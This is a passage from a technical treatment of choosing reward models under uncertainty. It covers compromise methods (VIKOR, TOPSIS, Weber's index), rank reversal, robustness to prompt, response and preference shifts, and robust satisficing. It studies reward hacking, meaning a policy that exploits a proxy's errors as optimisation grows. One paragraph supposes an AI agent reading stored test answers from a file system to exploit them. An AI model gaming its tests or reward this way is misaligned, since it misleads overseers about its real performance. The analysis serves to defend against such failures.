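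*Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, a later paper by the same researchers, lists the method's assumptions: people accept compromise as a way to resolve the conflict, they want the option closest to the ideal, and someone has evaluated every option on every criterion. Compromise isn't acceptable on minimum standards, such as a limit on harmful responses, so the developer should apply such standards first, as she would with the regret rule.

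### Distance from an ideal point

*Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2026) traces the approach to goal programming, which sets a target for each criterion and minimises the weighted deviations from the targets. Charnes and colleagues first used it in 1955 to work out executive pay. In the 1970s Yu and Zeleny took the ideal point as the target, and Zeleny's version became known as *compromise programming*.

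It starts by putting all criteria on a common scale. For option j and criterion i, the shortfall is

d_i(j) = (best_i − score_i(j)) / (best_i − worst_i),

where best_i and worst_i are the best and worst scores any option has on that criterion. The best option has a shortfall of 0 and the worst has a shortfall of 1, whatever the original units. With weights w_i that add up to 1, the distance from the ideal point is

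L_p(j) = (Σ_i (w_i · d_i(j))^p)^(1/p).

The exponent p determines how much a single large shortfall matters. At p = 1 the formula adds up the weighted shortfalls, and at p = 2 it gives the straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

If the developer scores current and shifted prompts separately, the three-model example has two criteria. At the midpoint of each range, the best scores are 91 on current prompts and 62 on shifted prompts, and the worst are 72 and 50. No model reaches the ideal point, which combines the two best scores. The two criteria have equal weight in the table.

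| Reward model | Shortfall, current prompts | Shortfall, shifted prompts | Average shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B is closest to the ideal point for every p.

Using a large p can also lead to a choice that no weighted average would support. If B's midpoints were 80 and 55, A or C would have a higher average than B whatever weights the developer put on the two kinds of prompt. B would also be rejected at p = 1, because its average shortfall would be 0.58. But its largest weighted shortfall would be 0.29, against 0.50 for A and C, so B would be chosen at a large p. This suits a developer who wants to avoid a serious weakness on either kind of prompt and would accept a slightly lower average.

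### VIKOR

Opricovic developed VIKOR to avoid committing to one value of p. It computes the sum of the weighted shortfalls, S, and the largest of them, R. It then combines the two:

Q = v · (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) + (1 − v) · (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min).

The minimum and maximum are taken over the options, and the option with the lowest Q is best. A value of v above 0.5 gives priority to doing well on most criteria, while a value below 0.5 lets a serious weakness on one criterion act more like a veto. Opricovic and Tzeng use 0.5. R, which they call a measure of individual regret, compares an option with the ideal point, so it differs from the regret in the worst-case regret rule.

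VIKOR returns a single winner only if the option with the lowest Q passes two checks. Its Q must be lower than the runner-up's by at least 1/(J − 1), where J is the number of options, and it must also rank first on S or R. Otherwise, the method returns a group of options. In the example, B has a Q of 0, while A and C both have a Q of 1. B's lead of 1 exceeds the required 0.5, and B ranks first on both S and R, so it is the single winner.

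VIKOR also includes a calculation of how far the weights can move before the winner changes. When the options are ranked by average shortfall alone, B stays first only while the weight on current prompts is between 44% and 55%. When they are ranked by largest weighted shortfall, B stays first while that weight is between 29% and 68%. A developer who relies on the average therefore needs a good reason for choosing weights close to equal.

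### TOPSIS

Hwang and Yoon published TOPSIS in 1981. It measures the distance to an ideal point and also to a *negative-ideal point*, which combines the worst score on every criterion. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of all options' squared scores on that criterion.
2. Multiply the results by the criterion weights.
3. Find each option's straight-line distance to the ideal point, D⁺, and to the negative-ideal point, D⁻.
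4. Pick the option with the highest closeness, D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻).

On the midpoints with equal weights, closeness is 0.55 for B, 0.52 for C and 0.48 for A, so TOPSIS also picks B.

Opricovic and Tzeng object that the formula provides no way to set how much each distance matters. An option can beat another that is closer to the ideal point just by being farther from the negative-ideal point. They also show that measuring the same quantity on a different scale, such as Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, can change the result of the first step.

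This is a serious problem for reward models, because their raw scores have no fixed zero. If the developer added 100 to every score on current prompts, the differences between the models would stay the same, but TOPSIS would now give A the highest closeness, at 0.67, with B at 0.57. The larger scores increase the divisor, so the differences on current prompts are smaller after division. Adding a constant doesn't change VIKOR's shortfalls, because VIKOR divides by the gap between the best and worst scores. A later version of TOPSIS does the same.

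### Using ranges instead of midpoints

Midpoints ignore the width of a range, so C's 35–65 on shifted prompts counts the same as 49–51 would. *Malmquist Productivity Index by Extended VIKOR Method Using Interval Numbers* argues that intervals can work better than a probability distribution when the decision maker can't easily specify the distribution, and credits Jahanshahloo and colleagues with extending TOPSIS to intervals. Sayadi, Heydari and Shahanaghi did the same for VIKOR in *Extension of VIKOR method for decision making problem with interval numbers* (2009). Their version ranks options by comparing intervals, using a number α to represent how optimistic the decision maker is.

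A simple calculation shows why such a number is needed. If the developer measures shortfalls on a scale from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit, the average shortfall is

- 0.43 to 0.58 for A
- 0.23 to 0.49 for B
- 0 to 0.55 for C

The intervals overlap, so she needs a further rule to rank them. She could put a weight on the upper end of each interval and the remaining weight on the lower end, as Hurwicz's rule does with values. C then has the lowest score until the weight on the upper end reaches about 0.81, above which B does. B ranked first on midpoints, but here it does so only if she is quite pessimistic. This is partly because C's wide range stretches the scale for shifted prompts from 12 points to 30, so a given weakness there counts for less.

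Other extensions supply the missing probabilities. *Multicriteria Group Decision-Making Under Uncertainty Using Interval Data and Cloud Models* (Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2020) uses intervals that experts give as ratings. Earlier methods assumed that every value in such an interval was equally likely. Khorshidi and Aickelin think experts are more confident about the middle, so they fit a normal distribution with its mean at the midpoint and a standard deviation of one sixth of the width. For C on shifted prompts, this gives a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so values below 40 have a probability of only about 2%. A normal distribution may describe an expert's opinion well, but an error range provides no evidence that values near its limits are rare.

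### A bad option can change the winner

Suppose someone adds a reward model, F, whose system has a quality of 60–62 on current prompts and 10–14 on shifted ones. F is worse than A, B and C on both, so nobody would choose it. But its midpoints, 61 and 12, become the worst scores, which changes the shortfalls.

| Reward model | Shortfall, current prompts | Shortfall, shifted prompts | Average shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall |
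|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| F | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

C now ranks first on both measures and therefore on Q. The worst-case value rule still picks A and the worst-case regret rule still picks B, because F never has the highest value.

This is called *rank reversal*. It happens because the shortfall formula sets an exchange rate between the criteria based on the range of the listed models' scores, so adding a model can change the rate. Before F was added, the scores spanned 19 points on current prompts and 12 on shifted ones, so a point on shifted prompts was worth about 1.6 points on current ones. With F, the spans are 30 and 50, and a point on shifted prompts is worth only 0.6, so C's weakness there matters much less. The developer turned to a compromise method because she had no agreed exchange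 rate, but the formula still applies one that she didn't choose.

C leads B by only 0.08 in Q, well below the 0.33 that VIKOR requires for a list of four options, so the method returns both B and C. This keeps B in contention, but if the developer can train only one system, she no longer has the clear recommendation she had before.

Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that adding or removing an option can change the ranking, and consider this logical if the ranking is a kind of competition. The comparison doesn't suit a developer well, because she wants a system that serves people, and she can't learn from F's existence how well B or C would do that.

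She could instead start by removing any option that is worse than another on every criterion. That eliminates F but doesn't solve the general problem. A model with a quality of 92–94 on current prompts and 10–14 on shifted ones would remain because it is the best on current prompts. Its low score on shifted prompts would stretch the scale almost as much as F did, and C would again rank first.

Opricovic and Tzeng also mention another remedy, which is to fix the best and worst values in advance. Suppose the developer fixes both scales at 0 to 100. C then has the lowest average shortfall and A has the lowest maximum shortfall, while VIKOR's combined score puts B first by a small margin. Adding F moves A into first place. The shortfalls of A, B and C stay the same, but VIKOR also rescales S and R before combining them, and F changes that rescaling. To make the ranking stable, the developer would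 have to fix the scales for S and R as well, and she would then have chosen all the exchange rates herself.

TOPSIS keeps B in first place when F is added, although A overtakes C for second. VIKOR and TOPSIS therefore give different winners from the same scores and weights. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (Wątróbski, Jankowski and colleagues, 2018) examines 56 methods and reports that such conflicts are common. It attributes them to differences in how methods use weights and define the best option, to rescaling that alters the effect of the weights, and to extra parameters such as VIKOR's v. It also notes that people often choose a method because they know it or have software for it. A developer could easily do the same, so she should at least check whether another method would change her choice.

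### The smallest ratio to the best score

Weber avoids comparisons with the worst score. His *performance index* for an option is its smallest ratio to the best attainable score on any criterion:

ρ(j) = min_i score_i(j) / best_i.

The rule picks the option with the highest index.

| Reward model | Ratio, current prompts | Ratio, shifted prompts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72/91 = 0.79 | 62/62 = 1.00 | 0.79 |
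| B | 82/91 = 0.90 | 57/62 = 0.92 | 0.90 |
| C | 91/91 = 1.00 | 50/62 = 0.81 | 0.81 |

B wins. Adding F makes no difference, because F doesn't have the best score on either kind of prompt and so leaves the other models' ratios unchanged.

The index also has a useful interpretation when the developer's colleagues agree to judge systems by a weighted average but disagree about the weights. For any set of weights, she can divide a system's weighted average by the highest weighted average of any system. Weber proves that the index equals the lowest value of this fraction over all possible weights.

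In the example, B's scores are at least 90% of the best score on both kinds of prompt, so its weighted average is at least 90% of the same weighted average of the best scores. No system can exceed that average of best scores, so B achieves at least 90% of the best result whatever the weights. It achieves exactly 90% when all the weight is on current prompts. With equal weights, B's average is 69.5 and C's is 70.5, so B achieves almost 99% of the best result.

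Choosing the highest index is thus a worst-case rule in which the weights are the unknown. It is closely related to the worst-case regret rule but uses ratios instead of differences. Compromise methods and worst-case rules are therefore less distinct than their separate literatures suggest. A rule can balance several criteria and still give a guarantee if the developer is clear about what is uncertain.

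When the scores are uncertain as well as the weights, the developer takes the worst ratio over all the values in the ranges. B's lowest ratio is 0.80, which occurs on shifted prompts when B is worth 52 and C is worth 65. The lowest ratio is 0.76 for A and 0.55 for C, so B still ranks first. The developer can also restrict the weights. If current prompts make up 60% to 80% of use, as estimated earlier, C always has the highest average, so its index rises to 1.

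Weber prefers ratios because they don't depend on units. In one of his examples, he compares five options on three criteria, where the best scores are 24, 22 and 60. Both equal weighting and the ordinary regret rule choose an option that scores 1, 2 and 60, mainly because the third criterion has the largest numbers. The index chooses an option that scores 12, 6 and 36. When Weber multiplies the scores on the three criteria by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the option that had the smallest maximum regret has the largest, while each option's index stays the same.

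The example also shows that the index ignores every ratio except an option's lowest. The winning option achieves 50%, 27% and 60% of the best scores. One of the options it beats, with scores of 22, 22 and 16, achieves 92%, 100% and 27%. It loses because its lowest ratio is 26.7%, against 27.3% for the winner. Many people would gladly accept that slightly lower minimum in exchange for doing far better on the other two criteria combined.

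Adding an option that is best on some criterion can also change the result. Adding E, the specialised model from the discussion of regret, to A, B and C raises the best midpoint on shifted prompts to 77.5. This lowers B's index to 0.74 but leaves A's at 0.79, so A ranks first. The worst-case regret rule switched from B to A for the same reason.

A more serious difficulty for reward models is that ratios depend on where zero lies. If the developer adds 100 to every score on shifted prompts, C's index rises to 0.93 while B's stays at 0.90, so C ranks first. If she instead adds 200 to every score on current prompts, A ranks first. Neither change affects how many points separate the models on either kind of prompt.

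Weber's method requires nonnegative scores, and he notes that subtracting the lowest score on each criterion always makes them so. But the subtraction makes the result depend on the lowest score again. With only A, B and C, B still has the highest index after the subtraction. With F added, C has an index of 0.76 and B has 0.70, so C wins, as it did under VIKOR.

The index therefore makes most sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as a pass rate. Even then, the developer has to decide which quantity to measure. Suppose one system passes 98% of the time and another passes 99%. The first looks about 99% as good if she compares pass rates, but only half as good if she compares failure rates, because it fails twice as often.

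### How multi-objective reward methods combine criteria

Developers who train language models for several goals face a similar scaling problem. They often use a separate reward model for each goal, and training does not put these models' scores on a common scale. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) groups existing methods by how they combine goals. Best-of-N sampling and some related methods merge the goals into one score before choosing a response. Other methods mix the outputs or parameters of several models in fixed proportions.

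Swiss-Knife guides a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's parameters. At each step, a smaller model proposes seven continuations, and three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The method rescales each scorer's ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the seven candidates. It then takes a weighted average of each candidate's ratings and compares the candidates in pairs, giving less importance to a difference when the scores are uncertain. Finally, it draws one candidate at random, with higher chances for the better ones.

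Karmakar and colleagues show that, if scores are not rescaled, a scorer's influence is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. In their experiment, the harmlessness scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0050 and the honesty scores 0.0008. With equal weights, harmlessness would have had about 52% of the influence and honesty about 9%.

Turning rescaling off for 60 prompts, each with seven sets of weights, lowered an automated judge's honesty score from 0.66 to 0.41 and its quality score from 0.79 to 0.60. Safety hardly changed. This matches the prediction that the honesty scorer would lose most of its influence. However, turning rescaling off also upset the balance between the scores and the pairwise comparisons, so the test doesn't isolate the effect on the weights.

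Rescaling also doesn't guarantee that putting more weight on a goal will raise its score. With all the weight on honesty, the judge's honesty score was 0.65, lower than the 0.69 that some mixed weights produced. Across the seven sets of weights, the correlation between a goal's weight and its score was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

Swiss-Knife's rescaling also depends on the other candidates, so a bad continuation could change how the method ranks two good ones. With equal weights, the same calculation on the midpoints of A, B and C ranks B first, but adding F puts C first. Pairwise comparison and random selection might reduce this effect in practice, but the rescaling would still depend on the other candidates.

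The researchers compared Swiss-Knife with the unassisted model and four other methods on 120 prompts. They summarised quality, safety and honesty with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. Swiss-Knife scored highest with 0.797, and the unassisted model came second with 0.750. The method with the highest safety score had a harmonic mean of only 0.474 and refused two thirds of the prompts, which shows why a developer might want a measure that rewards balance. None of the methods used TOPSIS, VIKOR or optimisation against an uncertainty set, so the results don't show whether a compromise ranking would produce better policies than robust optimisation.

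### What each rule picks

The table shows which model each rule ranks first among the original three, and again after adding either the uniformly bad F or the specialised E. The last four rules use midpoints, and equal weights where weights are required.

| Rule | A, B and C | With F added | With E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | A | A | A |
| Worst-case regret | B | B | A |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | B | B | B |
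| Equal weights | C | C | C |
| VIKOR, v = 0.5 | B | C | A |
| TOPSIS | B | B | B |
| Weber's index | B | B | A |

B appears most often, but the rules don't provide independent evidence for it, because several of them favour models with middling scores on both kinds of prompt, as B has. The last two columns are more informative about the rules themselves. The worst-case value rule, Hurwicz's rule and equal weighting score each model without reference to the others, so a new model can win under them but cannot reorder the existing ones. TOPSIS can reorder them, and it keeps the same winner here only because of these particular numbers.

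## Does a measured range still hold when the data or the policy changes?

The rules compared so far take the ranges for A, B and C as correct. A developer who has measured a range herself knows how far the proxy was from the true reward on particular prompts, for responses from the reference policy, and in the opinion of the people who supplied the labels. Any of these can change afterwards:

- In a *prompt shift*, users ask for things that the audit missed or covered only thinly.
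- In a *response shift*, the developer optimises the proxy, and the policy begins to give responses that the reference policy rarely gave.
- In a *preference shift*, people come to want something different, so the true reward itself changes.

More data of the original kind would not ensure that the range holds under any of these shifts. The developer can at least measure a response shift as it happens, because she causes it and has access to both policies.

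### New prompts

Suppose an audit finds an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. After release, 20% of prompts are of a new kind, and the proxy could be completely wrong about them. The average error could then be as high as

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24.

Most of that figure comes from prompts about which the audit gave no information.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train reward models to withstand such a shift. They consider every distribution of examples within a total variation distance ρ of the training data, where total variation is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For each small batch of human comparisons, their algorithm finds the weights within that distance that maximize the reward model's loss, then trains on the reweighted batch. In a batch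 of ten equally weighted comparisons, ρ = 0.2 lets the algorithm move all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, which then carries 30% of the total weight.

The researchers trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs from other sources. The scores are the percentages of pairs in which the model preferred the better response.

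| Radius ρ | Average | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

The best average came at a radius of 0.2, but the gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard errors (0.4 and 0.5). The reasoning score rose by 4.6 points, while the hard chat score fell by 2.5. Beyond 0.2, the average fell steeply. At a radius of 1, the algorithm may put all the weight on the hardest comparison in each batch, and the resulting reward models did no better than chance.

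The best radius also depended on the method and the test. When Mandal and colleagues trained policies, a radius of 0.1 gave the best RewardBench average for PPO, a standard algorithm. For Direct Preference Optimization, the best radius they tried was 0.4 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.8 on another. They could compare radii this way because they had labels for the unfamiliar data. A developer without such labels has to guess the radius, and the table suggests that guessing too high does far more damage than guessing too low. The algorithm also only reweights comparisons already in the training set, so it can prepare a reward model for a different mixture of familiar tasks but has no comparisons to reweight for a task missing from the data.

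### How selection widens a range

The effect of best-of-N sampling on an error range is easy to calculate. Suppose again that the average error is 0.05 on the reference policy's outputs, and the developer now uses best-of-16. A given response can win only if it appears among the 16, and the chance of that is at most 16 times its original probability. As in the earlier example with 100 responses, the average error can grow by no more than that factor:

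16 × 0.05 = 0.8.

The same limit follows from an exact formula that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses for responses with distinct scores. Best-of-N returns a response y with probability F^N − G^N, where F is the total reference probability of the responses that score no higher than y, and G is the total for those that score lower. This is at most N(F − G), which is N times the reference probability of y.

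The average error after best-of-16 selection comes close to 0.8 only if the errors are rare, large and among the responses the proxy scores highest. If the proxy overrates 0.5% of responses by 10 points, an average error of 0.05 across all responses, and ranks them above everything else, best-of-16 returns one of them 7.7% of the time and the average error rises to 0.77. If no error can exceed 1 point, the worst case is that the proxy overrates its top 5% of responses by 1 point each. Best-of-16 then returns an overrated response 56% of the time, for an average error of 0.56. If the errors are all among the proxy's lowest-scoring responses, selection almost eliminates them.

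A change in prompts can raise the error further. If the measured average error is 0.05 points, no error exceeds 1 point, and 20% of prompts are new, the average error under best-of-16 selection could reach about 0.65 points. This is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 1, where 0.56 is the worst-case average error on the old prompts.

### A limit that grows with the policy's drift

Training can raise a response's probability by far more than a factor of 16. Wang and colleagues therefore use a limit that depends on how far the policy as a whole has moved. If h is the size of the proxy's error on a response, then for any positive number λ,

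E_π[h] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λh)]) / λ.

The left side is the average error on the new policy's responses. On the right, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from the reference policy, and the other term summarizes the errors on the reference policy's responses. That term averages an exponential, so it gives large errors much more weight than an ordinary average does.

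Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. The table applies the inequality to the two cases above at that divergence, using the λ that gives the lowest limit in each.

| Errors on the reference policy's outputs | Average error before | Worst under best-of-16 | Limit for any policy with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of responses overrated by 1 point | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
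| 0.5% of responses overrated by 10 points | 0.05 | 0.77 | 4.8 |

The limits differ sixfold although the average error and the drift are the same. A trained policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 could give the badly overrated responses a probability of 48%, whereas best-of-16 gives them 7.7%. A developer who knows only the average error can't tell which row applies to her, so she can't calculate the limit.

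Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the term for the reference policy is unknown. They treat it as a constant, because the reference policy doesn't change during training, and let the error budget for each prompt grow with drift:

budget = starting value + α · KL.

The budget for each prompt is small when the policy has hardly moved on it and grows as the policy moves further. The KL term only sets the size of the budget and does not penalise the policy directly. The reported setting is α = 10, chosen by testing on held-out prompts scored by a stronger reward model.

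This budget changes in the right direction, but the inequality doesn't prove that it is large enough. The factor α corresponds to 1/λ, and changing λ also changes the constant. With 5% of responses overrated by 1 point, λ = 4 allows an error of 0.33 plus 0.25 times the KL divergence, and λ = 1 allows 0.08 plus 1 times the KL divergence. Combining the small constant from λ = 1 with the slow growth from λ = 4 doesn't give a valid limit. The inequality also limits the average error over the policy's responses, while the budget limits the total error across all possible responses to a prompt.

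Training can move a policy much further than best-of-N practically can. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the policy with the highest gold reward had a KL divergence of about 32, which best-of-N would need more than 300 trillion draws to reach. Simple limits on the change in error are useless at that distance. For example, Wahi notes that if all errors lie within an interval of width M, the average overrating can change by at most M · √(KL/2). Once the KL divergence reaches 2, this limit is at least M, and the average could never change by more than M anyway. A developer who trains that far has to measure the error again on the new policy's responses.

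### Two proxies with flaws in different places

How much a range widens also depends on which responses the proxy misjudges. Wahi calculates this exactly for an invented case with five possible responses and two proxies. One proxy overrates two rare responses, d and e, and the other overrates the most common response, a.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rare-flaw proxy | Common-flaw proxy |
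|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 0.31. On its outputs, the rare-flaw proxy has an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for the common-flaw proxy. An auditor would rightly prefer the rare-flaw proxy, but would learn little about what happens when someone optimises it.

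Wahi compares three ways of optimising. Flexible optimisation can shift probability freely between the five responses and follows the solution to KL-penalised training as the penalty weakens. Best-of-N draws up to 4,096 responses. Bounded conditioning, a stand-in for editing a model's instructions, can tilt the probabilities only along one fixed direction and only by a limited amount. The table gives the true reward each method achieves.

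| Method | Rare flaw, highest | Rare flaw, at full strength | Common flaw, at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimisation | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-N | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the rare-flaw proxy, best-of-N does best at 8 draws, where it usually finds response c. At 16 draws, the true reward has fallen to 0.63 and the average error has risen from 0.05 to 0.33. With thousands of draws, it nearly always returns e. Bounded conditioning avoids this because it can't concentrate on e, but its limits don't protect against the common flaw, because response a was already the most likely and a small tilt is enough to make it dominate.

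A policy's KL distance from the original policy is therefore an unreliable guide to harm. In another of Wahi's examples, three responses start out equally likely and the proxy overrates one of them by 1 point, so the average overrating is 0.33. A policy at a KL distance of 0.28 reduces that average to 0.15 by shifting probability away from the overrated response. Another policy, at a distance of only 0.013, raises it to 0.40 because it shifts probability towards that response.

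Language models show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model generate up to 512 answers to each reasoning problem and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring one. They knew the correct answers, so they could measure the true reward, accuracy. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied, difficult tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%.

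They address this by estimating how unusual each response is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses to the school mathematics problems. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on, and the method lowers the response's score accordingly. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model's scores and picking the least unusual response gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. Although the network was not trained on tasks of that kind, its estimates of unusualness were more useful there than the reward model's scores.

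This kind of penalty widens the range for rare responses, as the rare-flaw proxy requires. It wouldn't catch the common flaw, because response a is typical. Yu and colleagues also choose the strength of the penalty, so the lowered score is not a proven lower limit on the true reward.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Measuring a proxy's error on the reference policy's outputs cannot bound its error on behavior the reference policy never produces. The worst-case guarantee of Liu and colleagues therefore covers only policies that stick to behavior the reference policy sometimes produces. Each condition they place on the true reward is an average over the reference policy's outputs, and behavior with zero probability doesn't affect that average.

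When the reference policy's probability for a response is tiny but not zero, the formula applies and the penalty becomes severe. The earlier policy, with an average proxy score of 1.5 standard deviations and a χ² divergence of 3, had a guaranteed gain of 0.68 at a correlation of 0.8. Suppose it also gives 1% probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a million. That response alone adds 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100 to χ², and the guaranteed gain falls to about −4.8, so the developer can no longer be sure of any improvement.

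Wahi points out that a standard language model gives every permitted sequence of words some positive probability unless its settings exclude some. But a possible response can still be so rare that nobody has ever judged it. Suppose a developer checks 400 responses and never sees a certain kind of failure. At 95% confidence, its probability could still be as high as about 0.75%. If the proxy scores this failure above other responses, best-of-16 could return it 11% of the time, and training could make it common.

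New tools allow behaviour that was previously impossible. An AI agent that gains access to a file system can open files the reference policy could not reach, and one of them might contain the answers to its test. Earlier audits don't cover this behaviour. Wahi argues that blocking it can be more direct than penalising drift, because it keeps the agent from reading the stored answers and exploiting them.

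The developer can also search for the errors. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) study simulators used to train agents, which have the same weakness as reward models. A simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one step that an agent learns to repeat. They show that finding the policy that best exposes such errors is a training problem with the simulator's error as the reward. In continuous control tasks, collecting data from the states that policy visits reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. For a reward model, this would mean training a policy to find disputed or overrated responses and having people label them, so that the measured range covers behaviour that ordinary sampling would miss.

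### When people's preferences change

A measured range can become wrong when preferences change, even if the prompts and responses stay the same. Mandal and colleagues mention that preferences may drift over time, but they tested their method on unfamiliar tasks, not on preferences recorded at different times.

The effect is easy to bound if someone has measured the change. When errors are in points, they add up: if the proxy is within 5 points of the old true reward, and the new true reward is within 3 points of the old one, the proxy is within 8 points of the new one. Correlations lose more than one might expect. If the proxy has a correlation of r₁ with the old true reward, and the old and new true rewards have a correlation of r₂, the proxy's correlation with the new one is at least

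r₁r₂ − √(1 − r₁²) · √(1 − r₂²).

With r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.9, this is only 0.46. For the policy with a guaranteed gain of 0.68, the guarantee falls to −0.08, although people's preferences have barely moved. The loss is this large only if preferences change on exactly the things the proxy already misses, but that is possible given the two correlations.

A developer can estimate r₂ by asking people to rate a sample of old responses again. She can't use old labels for this, however many she has.

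### Larger sets and extra test sets

The worst-case rules can account for a possible shift by using a larger uncertainty set. Suppose the developer in the three-model example doubts her ranges for shifted prompts and extends each by 5 points in both directions. A's lowest value is still the highest, so the worst-case value rule still picks A, but the guarantee falls from 60 to 55. B's largest regret rises from 13 to 23 while A's stays at 22, so the worst-case regret rule switches from B to A. Extending the ranges by less than 4.5 points would not have changed that rule's choice.

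Compromise methods that use midpoints don't respond to wider ranges, but they can account for a shift if the developer adds each unfamiliar test set as another criterion. A system that does well on familiar prompts and badly on legal questions or prompts in Swahili would then have a visible shortfall. The result depends on how many such sets the developer adds. If she added a second shifted test set with the same scores as the first and weighted all three sets equally, A would have the lowest average shortfall instead of B.

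Separate criteria can also improve the proxy itself. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that leading methods against reward hacking struggled on data unlike the reward model's training data, and that detailed scores for several attributes of a response helped. Good attribute data are scarce, so reward models trained only on these scores tend to be weak. The researchers therefore trained one network to predict both which response people prefer and the attribute scores. The attribute scores made the preference predictions harder to exploit on unfamiliar data. The preference data also improved the attribute scores enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to beat one with 70 billion.

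These improvements were measured on the unfamiliar data that the researchers tested. Unlike the joint training or a compromise ranking, a worst-case rule gives a limit on the error under untested conditions, provided that the true reward lies inside the set. But enlarging the set lowers performance, and the reward models trained with a radius of 0.4 show that the drop can be steep.

### Fixing a target instead of a range

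With *robust satisficing*, the developer doesn't have to say how large the shift will be. She chooses a level of performance that would be good enough and looks for the option that meets it most reliably as conditions move away from those she measured. Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing*, or aiming for a satisfactory result instead of the best one.

Suppose all three reward models perform at the bottom of their ranges, and the share of shifted prompts is unknown. As that share rises from 0% to 100%, A's quality falls from 70 to 60, B's from 80 to 52, and C's from 90 to 35. The table shows the largest share of shifted prompts at which each model's average quality still meets the target.

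| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 65 | 50% | 54% | 45% |
| 75 | Never meets it | 18% | 27% |

A developer who needs 60 would choose A, one who needs 65 would choose B, and one who needs 75 would choose C. The choice depends on the target, but a target may be easier to defend than a range because a company often knows what quality its users would accept, even when it has no idea how many will ask unusual questions.

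Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, use a different measure, which they call *fragility*. It is the smallest number k, not below zero, for which

expected value ≥ target − k · (size of the shift)

holds for every possible shift. The rule picks the option with the lowest k. An option with a k of 10 might miss the target by up to 1 point after a shift of 0.1 and by up to 5 points after a shift of 0.5.

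Fragility and the largest tolerable shift can lead to different choices. At a target of 65, A has a fragility of 5, B of 13 and C of 30, so A is the choice by fragility, even though B meets the target under slightly larger shifts. Once A misses the target, it misses by little, while B's quality keeps falling quickly. At a target of 75, A misses even with no shift, and B has a lower fragility (23) than C (40). A developer should choose by the largest tolerable shift if the target is a strict legal minimum, and by the lowest fragility if small misses are harmless.

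Saday and colleagues compared their method, robust satisficing, with worst-case optimisation over a set of fixed size. In an artificial problem, they tested the worst-case method with the correct radius for the set, a third of that radius and three times that radius. It found the satisfactory option only with the correct radius, while robust satisficing found it without being given one. The problem somewhat favoured robust satisficing, because only one option could meet the target under the true conditions and it was the one that robust satisficing selects.

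They also simulated insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, who have to estimate how much carbohydrate is in a meal and often get it wrong. The target was a blood glucose level within 10 mg/dl of the ideal. The worst-case method could do better than robust satisficing when it was given the exact size of the estimation error each time, but it did worse when the size it was given was too small or too large.

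A developer choosing a proxy will rarely know the exact size of the shift, which is a reason to use robust satisficing, but she must be able to state a meaningful target. A pass rate or an improvement over the reference policy would work, but a raw reward-model score wouldn't, because it has no fixed zero. The target must also be attainable before any shift, or the rule has no solution. The guarantee weakens as the shift grows. With a fragility of 13 and a complete shift, a system could fall 13 points short of its target and still satisfy the guarantee.

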